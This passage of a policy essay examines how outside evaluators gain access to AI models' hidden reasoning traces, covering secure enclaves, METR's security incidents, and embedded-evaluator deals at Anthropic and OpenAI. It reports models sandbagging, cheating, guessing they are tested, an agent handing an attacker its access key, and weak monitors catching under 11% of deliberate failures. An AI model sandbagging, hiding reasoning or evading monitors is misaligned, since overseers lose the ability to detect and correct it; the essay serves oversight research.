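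Architecture scored only 17 out of 25 in the comparison of possible disclosures, largely because it is commercially sensitive, but Davies and Bearman still included it. They report that Anthropic would "generally seek" to share such information with outside evaluators if it were "highly relevant" to assessing risk. Architectural information shows only how much a model could reason without writing that reasoning down, so an evaluator still has to test how much the model actually does this.

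### Five difficult applicants

An academic who studies deception in reasoning models may belong to a university group that also trains models. Banning such groups would exclude much of the available expertise, because many of the people who understand traces best have trained models themselves. But a thousand well-chosen traces can be enough to teach a weak model to reason, and traces could leak by accident. For example, a student might add the files to a training set without knowing where they came from.

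Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean team" used in company mergers, which reads the other company's confidential material and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. The academic could likewise agree not to work on the group's training projects for a fixed period. That would justify letting the academic read traces where nobody can copy them, but it probably wouldn't justify unlimited requests through an interface.

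Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator working for rival companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But an evaluator with a single client depends on that client for its income. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid this, and mention that other fields limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. An auditor would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. They acknowledge that there may be too few frontier companies for this, unless auditors also find other work. Financially independent auditors will therefore usually work for competitors.

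Excluding them would also make it harder to compare companies the way METR did when it assessed internal models at four of them. The risk depends on which traces the evaluator reads. One team could compare how every company's model reasons about the same test problems. Traces from training runs and internal use reveal more, so it would make sense for a separate team to read each company's.

The third applicant is a foreign government's institute. Davies and Bearman list "governments" without distinguishing between them, while Hurel and colleagues leave government regulators and law enforcement out of their framework. Britain's AISI has examined the raw reasoning of Astra, an American model, so being foreign does not by itself prevent access. But a Chinese institute would have little chance of the same access while American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting reasoning from American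 models. Export controls may also prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could act as intermediaries between rival governments. An auditor would read the traces and tell both governments whether a company had kept to an agreement, without passing the text on. This would require something like AAL-4, which doesn't exist yet, so until it does, a tier for "governments" will in practice include only allied governments.

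A critic whom the company would never choose can get access only if someone else makes the decision. According to Brundage and colleagues, letting companies pick their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may suspect that the next contract does. Several proposals would take the decision away from the company. Bucknall and Trager would give it to their proposed independent board, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator. Shevlane suggests that governments could require companies to give outside researchers some minimum level of access.

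An independent board could ask whether a critic who requests access can keep the traces safe, has a sound method and needs the raw text to answer their research question. Past criticism of the company wouldn't count against them. The company may reasonably worry that a hostile reader will publish the most alarming sentence out of thousands. Requiring all readers to report how they chose the passages they quote, and how common such passages were, would address this worry better than banning critics.

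The last applicant wants to replicate a result from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests. Suppose the card says that a monitor caught 80% of the runs in which the model deliberately did badly. To check that figure to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the researcher needs about this many such runs:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

This assumes the runs are independent. A similar number of honest runs would help check for false alarms and bring the total to about 500 traces. A company could allow that under a strict quota.

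But replication can mean either rerunning the test and using the new traces to see whether the score holds up, or reading the transcripts from the company's original run to check whether it scored its own test correctly. Under the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, new traces are available at AL1, but transcripts of internal evaluations are available only at AL3. A researcher without AL3 access could therefore find that a score was wrong and have no way of finding out why.

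The researcher also needs the exact model that the card describes. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies keep old versions available to researchers after releasing new ones. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card, and few academic studies are finished that quickly.

### Contracted evaluators and independent academics

METR, Apollo Research and AISI have all read raw traces by arrangement with the developers. Evaluators like these can test a model before release, when their findings could still delay it, and they have the staff and security systems for this work. Their main limitation is time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, and as of January 2026 they knew of no company that had allowed more than 20 business days. Apollo had two days with Astra's visible reasoning.

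Academics can choose their own questions and spend years on them. They could study, for instance, why GPT-5 kept writing "marinade" in its reasoning, which METR couldn't work out. The answer is unlikely to decide whether a company releases a model next month, so a contracted evaluator with only a few weeks has little reason to look for it. It could still matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to monitor later models. Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers in 2023 and found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models.

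Independence also creates problems for academics. An AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 or more, which is beyond most university research budgets, so a scheme designed around audit firms would exclude many academics even if it formally admitted them. Confidentiality is also harder on people whose careers depend on publishing. Bucknall and Trager note that researchers who receive sensitive information may be unable to publish results that rely on it. Academics would need to know before starting which findings the company could block.

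Companies have opened closed models to academics before. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) cites OPT-175B, a 2022 language model that Meta made available to researchers in universities, government and civil society through an access programme. It also raises the question of how such programmes can avoid favouring institutions that are already well connected, which is a danger for any tier that relies on trust. Mozilla's report recommends that companies run structured access programmes for researchers and adopt "safe harbour" policies, which protect people who test models in good faith.

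OPT-175B came out before companies were hiding their models' reasoning, so its programme didn't have to deal with raw traces. Academics with no agreement can study the traces of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and publish whatever they find. That is enough to develop and test methods for reading traces, but to check what a company says about a closed model, they would need to be among the "accredited researchers" that Davies and Bearman have in mind.

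## Secure environments for reading traces

After a company agrees to let an evaluator read its raw traces, the two sides must decide where the reading will happen. The company can send the text to the evaluator's computers or keep it in a secure research environment, a controlled physical or digital place where people can study sensitive data but not freely take it away.

The table compares four arrangements by how well they guard against bulk copying (which could help a rival distill the model), theft from the evaluator, and a reader who deliberately breaks the rules.

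| Arrangement | Bulk copying | Theft from the evaluator | Dishonest reader | Use with raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface feeding the evaluator's systems | Quotas limit it | No protection after delivery | No protection after delivery | Yes, including for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Workspace hosted by the developer | Difficult | A stolen login works until someone notices | Can photograph the screen | Apparently only proposed |
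| Controlled room or company laptop | Difficult | Little to steal | Can remember passages, or photograph a laptop | Yes, on OpenAI's premises |
| Protected computing environment | Very difficult | Little to steal | Sees only results | Only proposed; pilots used other data |

### Sending traces through an interface

METR (2026) used a restricted interface to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's software gave the model a task, and OpenAI's servers sent back the raw trace along with the model's actions. METR looked for cheating and wrote up its findings, then sent the text to OpenAI for approval before publishing it, as their agreement required.

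Evaluators benefit most when they can send prompts to the company's model and receive the traces. They can usually analyze the traces with their own tools and return to them months later. The company protects itself mainly by limiting the number of requests. The company also receives every prompt, so it could learn what the test contains.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe what can go wrong when outsiders evaluate general-purpose AI remotely. They rate twelve scenarios on two five-point scales, one for how capable an attacker must be and one for how much the harm depends on intent. The scenarios range from a state breaking in to steal a model, which scores highest on both scales, to someone accidentally posting an access key online, which scores lowest on both. Both incidents that METR reported in 2026 involved ordinary mistakes.

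### METR's safeguards and two incidents

In February 2026, METR described how it protects what companies share with it. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its output. Most services accept logins only from approved devices, and METR's computers run only approved programs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, partly because even denying that METR has access to a model reveals information.

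In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the spring. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer. A flaw in an AI-written app disabled the login check and left the computer open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in computing credit. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of credit and the developer had provided this credit for free.

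The stolen key worked only with public models and gave no access to hidden reasoning. METR keeps the keys that give that access behind stricter barriers. If the attacker had obtained one of those keys, they could have spent three weeks requesting traces on any subject they chose.

The May incident came closer to exposing traces. METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that would have let a visitor query unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some data from a category that covers both private models' output and hidden reasoning. METR did not specify which of the two it had included. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time and tried this part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any private data. METR had shut the site down after a tip-off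 about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported.

METR worked with outside security consultants on both investigations, and its conclusion that nobody took sensitive data seems reasonable. But anyone who found the bug could have accessed sensitive model output, even though METR had detailed safeguards. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a security lead. A university group may have no security staff, which strengthens the case for letting it read traces on the company's systems.

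### Working on the company's systems

In a hosted workspace, the traces stay on the company's servers and the evaluator logs in remotely. The evaluator would read, search and annotate the traces with whatever tools the company had installed. Someone at the company would then check the evaluator's notes and figures before releasing them for publication.

Tlaie and Farrell suggest isolating the network and limiting its speed, so that nobody can quickly remove a large amount of data. Such a limit protects a model's weights much better than it protects text. Suppose data can leave at only one kilobyte per second:

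- The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 63 years.
- A collection of traces totalling 1.3 billion tokens, at about four bytes each, would take 60 days.
- A single trace of 1,000 tokens would take four seconds.

The company can also record every search. These records would help it catch someone opening many traces for no good reason, but they would also show the company what the evaluator suspects. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, which is hard to guarantee on servers that the company runs.

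A controlled room protects the company more because the company can also control what people bring in. Brundage and colleagues mention monitored company laptops as another option. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to remote access, but in 2025 they considered it unfeasible as a general requirement because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body existed to settle the terms. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime.

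METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a voluntary visit of this kind, and its public report shows how material from a trace can get from a controlled site into print. OpenAI retrieved the transcripts from its records. On site, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search a sample for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unintended, and picked out passages as evidence. Their draft quoted an agent's remark that the user had authorised only the target server. OpenAI checked the draft and let METR publish the remark word for word.

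The investigators depended on OpenAI for tools as well as data. The company's filters for cybersecurity requests interfered with their analysis until OpenAI turned them off. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the higher limit, a single pass through 1.3 billion tokens would take about three minutes instead of 33. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to request each dataset.

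The METR team did much of the writing away from OpenAI, without the transcripts. To say who had given one agent its assignment, they had to infer it from a passage they already had. After they left for the last time, OpenAI made two rounds of redactions, and METR published ten days after the visit. The arrangement was inconvenient, but it kept the full set of transcripts at OpenAI. A break-in at METR would have exposed, at most, the drafts and supporting extracts.

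### Letting code read the traces

A protected computing environment could analyse traces without showing them to the evaluator at all. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't look inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for testing models in an enclave. Adapted to traces, it might work like this:

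1. The company provides invented traces in the same format as the real ones. The evaluator uses them to write and test its code, which might include an AI monitor.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, which both sides check against the software they expect.
3. Both sides approve the evaluator's code, and the company loads the real traces in encrypted form.
4. The code reads the traces and produces a result, such as "the monitor flagged 31 of 2,000 traces".
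5. The enclave releases the result, which the evaluator can publish, and shuts down.

The evaluator may not want to show the company exactly what its monitor looks for. The procedure lets either side hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. If the evaluator hid what its monitor looks for, the company would find it harder to train its next model to avoid the monitor.

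Nobody appears to have tried this with reasoning traces, but there have been pilots with other material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report one in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a 2024 test by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential tests. Agreeing on one computation and running it took 28 minutes. The run itself took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time proposing and approving the code.

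Google DeepMind announced a more realistic pilot, using its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

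But AVERI's staff read the responses, so the pilot does not show that an evaluator can do useful work when the enclave hides the model's output, as an enclave for traces would have to. An earlier OpenMined project is a closer precedent. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how, in 2023, the project let outside researchers study private viewing data from the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing the data itself.

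The Gemini pilot also required more trust in Google than the full procedure would. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that runs Gemini, because some of it is proprietary, and Google's own service verified the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. An enclave for stored traces could avoid part of this problem, because it would need to run only the monitor, not the developer's model, and the monitor could be an open-weight model.

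The larger drawback is that the evaluator must know in advance what to look for. METR's staff noticed by reading traces by hand that GPT-5 was guessing which test it was in. A monitor for sandbagging would not have detected this. The fingerprint shows which code ran, but not whether the company loaded all the relevant traces, so it would not have revealed that OpenAI's first selection of Hugging Face transcripts was incomplete.

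Combining the methods would probably work better. An enclave could search millions of traces, and then, in a controlled room, the evaluator could read a random sample that includes some traces the monitor hadn't flagged.

### Checking what leaves

Researchers who study tax or medical records often work in similar secure environments. They mostly take out tables and statistics, which trained staff check first. A typical rule is to withhold any figure that describes fewer than about ten people, because a table showing three patients with a rare disease in one town could identify them.

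Similar rules could work for counts of flagged traces. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide what any one record contributed. If the noise typically changes a count by one or two, a count of 600 is still useful, but a count of three may not be. METR's finding that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human would be hard to report this way.

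Numbers can also hide text. A six-digit number holds about 20 bits. A trace of 1,000 tokens has roughly 4,000 characters, or 32,000 bits at eight bits each, so a dishonest evaluator could write code that hides the whole trace in about 1,600 such numbers. A short table has too few numbers for this, but a spreadsheet with a six-digit score for each of 2,000 traces has enough. The company therefore has to limit the size of the results as well as inspect the code.

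The comparison with tax and medical records fails when the evidence is a quotation, because a trace is free text and a minimum count can't show whether a sentence is safe to release. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and left one out because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI also replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]" to protect its intellectual property. Software that looked for passwords or personal details would probably have missed the name.

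Personal information can be hard to detect too. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests in which models had confidential records they were not supposed to reveal. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records. A filter that searched for the original wording would miss the translated text.

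Whoever checks a quotation therefore has to understand it and know which details are confidential. For a company's trade secrets, that person will usually be one of its employees, who may also have reason to remove passages that are merely embarrassing.

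## Evaluators inside the companies and their freedom to publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with far more access than an interface can provide. They then had to agree with the evaluators on how much the company could remove from a report and whether the evaluator could tell anyone what it had removed.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

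GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on September 21, describes embedded evaluators as having employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and Casper, who had worked on earlier proposals for levels of access, helped write it. The paper argues that embedding allows deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security. It calls for continuous assessments, with a detailed report at least every quarter.

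Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three problems with the older practice of testing the finished model shortly before its release. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before then. The danger also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which no test of a finished model could have caught because it happened during development.

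Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. OpenAI had already given several outside testers direct access to the chain of thought by November 2025, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They could read the model's reasoning in response to their own prompts, but an evaluator inside the company is much better placed to ask for traces from the developer's tests, internal use and training runs.

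### The pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On September 12, 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" there too.

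Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. The companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree.
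3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. Redactions are limited in time and protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
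5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant employees one-on-one.

The conditions don't mention raw traces, but the fifth would cover any that the company's own risk staff can read. Many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI, but academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed.

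Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over publications. One of those people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

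Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports and said that it redacts confidential information. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, so that part of the account doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

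### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme on October 15. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

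Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

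Without access to customer data, evaluators can't see customers' conversations, whose traces raise the most serious privacy problems. Withholding architectural details is more of a problem, since METR relied on them in its four-company assessment when judging how far to trust traces. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when it judges that the stakes justify it.

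### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi quotes much of the announcement.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had asked for. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

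Apollo's task is the most relevant to raw reasoning. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating "subversion", which means a model undermining the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned or under control. OpenAI's announcement lists four claims for them to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
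2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a search of internal records can find only attempts that leave detectable signs. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions the model deliberately got wrong. If Apollo searched internal records with a monitor that weak and found one attempt, it would probably have missed about eight others, and if it found none, it would have learned little about whether any had occurred.

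Apollo could estimate the detection rate by telling a model to subvert a safeguard in a set of test runs, then counting how many of those runs OpenAI's monitors flagged from the reasoning alone. The estimate could be too high, because a model that is told to misbehave may write about it more openly than one with its own reason to hide it.

OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a grader could see the model's chain of thought for two weeks of training, Apollo would have to find this in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm it in writing before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

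This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be wrong or repeat a rumour. It causes more trouble when combined with OpenAI's control over who talks to Apollo. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told its reporters that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

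Employees may have another reason to be careful. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three have criticised the new terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he spent part of his last week at the company watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, though Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

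### The dispute over Apollo's access

The terms were soon in dispute. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the evaluators' initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's account that they had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

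Both accounts could be accurate. One very large run can supply an enormous number of transcripts and still be only one part of one model's training. Those transcripts would help Apollo with the first claim, about incentives, at least for that model, but they couldn't show whether agents had attempted subversion while working for OpenAI's staff. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

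Apollo plans two reports, one on training and a later one on the other three claims, so OpenAI may still widen the access. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work has already been useful, because without it readers might have learned of the disagreement only from the final report, or not at all.

### Whether the agreements include raw traces

Transluce has the clearest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises "access to raw chains of thought" for a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce can run some of its own evaluations on these models, so it should be able to read the raw reasoning that its prompts produce. It can also review many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, but the terms don't specify whether those include the raw reasoning.

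Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI is to supply results from reinforcement learning training runs "with available reasoning traces and rewards", according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The rewards would help Apollo check whether training favoured innocent-looking reasoning. The terms promise only "available" material, so some may be missing, and they allow OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

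OpenAI describes METR's access as including "training and eval rollouts", which are records of the model's attempts at its tasks, but doesn't say whether these contain the chain of thought. They probably do, because METR could hardly investigate misalignment well without it and OpenAI has given METR raw reasoning traces before.

The published descriptions of METR's access at Anthropic don't mention raw traces either. But if METR sees roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, it should be able to read whatever traces those teams can, apart from customers' conversations. Anthropic also gave METR raw traces from its most capable internal model for the four-company assessment.

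The largest gap in access concerns traces from OpenAI's internal use. Apollo is supposed to assess whether models attempted subversion during that use, but for the first stage OpenAI promises "flagged behaviors" and access to its monitoring systems. Apollo would also need a random sample of the unflagged cases.

### Approval, redaction and silent exit

A company can control an evaluator's report in several ways. A right of approval lets it block publication. A right of redaction lets it remove passages, within limits that depend on how the contract defines confidential information. The evaluator may have the right to disclose that a redaction happened, or to argue publicly that it was unjustified. A company may also be able to leave an assessment without anyone announcing it, which can be called a silent exit.

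The table shows how these rights have differed. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitors in July and August, and the terms of their review come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Assessment | What the company controls | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the published post | That OpenAI's approval was required |
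| METR on internal models at four companies | Which non-public evidence appears | Whether redactions removed anything important |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitors | Redaction of a broad public summary | No redactions, unless OpenAI agrees |
| METR at Anthropic | Redaction in narrow categories set in advance | Redactions, and whether it considers them justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information; attestation of staff statements | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
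| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, according to the post's note on independence. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing worse or the company would not approve anything worse. METR was still able to report how often Sol cheated, so the approval process did not prevent serious criticism, though it may have prevented other disclosures.

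The four-company report includes more detail about the companies' influence over what was published. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", in METR's words. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

But a statement about redactions covers only the companies in the report, and participants could leave without an announcement. There is no evidence that any did, but if a fifth company had withdrawn after a bad result, the published report would look the same. The new embedded assessments have less of this problem because the companies announced them in advance, and people will ask why if Apollo's four months end without a report.

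The definition of confidential information matters most for quotations. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could describe almost any sentence from an unpublished trace. Apollo's terms add that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but a passage can easily be both confidential and embarrassing. Anthropic's narrower categories make it harder to remove a passage just because it is unpublished.

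Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, even if it doesn't quote a trace. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in such a model, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings.

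### When the decisive trace cannot be quoted

How much a missing quotation matters depends on what it was meant to prove. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model planned to conceal its actions, based on the line "keep this off the main log". The line could reflect an attempt to avoid detection or to keep a busy log readable. If the evaluator can publish only the paraphrase, readers have to accept the evaluator's interpretation. They could form their own if they saw the line and a few sentences around it.

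The public version of METR's report on GPT-5 leaves out some longer extracts from the reasoning traces. Readers therefore can't test METR's view that words such as "marinade" were unintelligible, because the missing context might have helped someone else explain them.

Quotations matter less when the finding is a count, and an evaluator has nothing to quote if no trace contained a plan to cheat. If an evaluator reports that 31 of 2,000 traces mention cheating, a few examples help show what counted as a mention, but readers mainly need to know how the evaluator chose the traces and how often its monitor makes mistakes.

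If the key quotation is missing, a reader can look for other support, such as a visible action that matches the paraphrase or a second outsider who has read the passage. METR filled that second role in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It saw non-public evidence, including some unredacted material, and judged the redactions justified on balance. The board committee that will receive Transluce's full findings can play a similar role, though it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

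The right to object to a redaction is also valuable when nobody uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies remove something important from 20% of reports. An evaluator that is free to object does so in 80% of those cases and never complains without cause. If it publishes a report and doesn't object, the chance that something important is missing falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

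If the evaluator has no right to object, readers learn nothing from its silence and the chance remains 20%. If it has the right but fears losing access, and so objects in only one in five cases where it should, the chance falls only to about 17%, so a right that the evaluator is afraid to use helps readers little.

This fear is realistic. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Reuters reports that they also acknowledged considering, when drafting and redacting, the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A list of the company's redactions would not include anything the evaluators left out for that reason.

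### Leaks to rivals and the choice of evaluators

The companies' main argument for these controls is that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. This is more plausible for embedded evaluators, who may see how a company trains its next model, than for those who only send prompts. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

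Observers would also learn what the evaluators suspected, which could help the company prepare its answers. An internal barrier at the evaluation organisation seems better. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such measures address leaks directly, so they weaken the case for broad control over publication, although published text can also reveal secrets.

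Critics object that the companies choose who examines them. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the teams and sets different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms support the point about approval. They let OpenAI screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is somewhat narrower than a general right of approval. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

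Money is only part of the problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The details of the longer assessment planned for 2027 are not final.

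Other critics doubt that such small teams can do the job. Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He welcomes METR's access but thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

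The arithmetic supports him on raw traces. Six people each reading 50 transcripts every working day for four months would read about 26,000, less than half of the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed to compare Astra with its predecessor. The evaluators will therefore have to leave most of the reading to AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote afterwards that the output of such models was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

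## Reporting on reasoning in system cards

Six embedded evaluators can read only a small share of a company's traces, and most outsiders will never read any. A developer can also measure the traces it keeps hidden and publish the results, usually in the system card for a new model. Rivals get no text to train on, but readers have to trust the developer's measurements.

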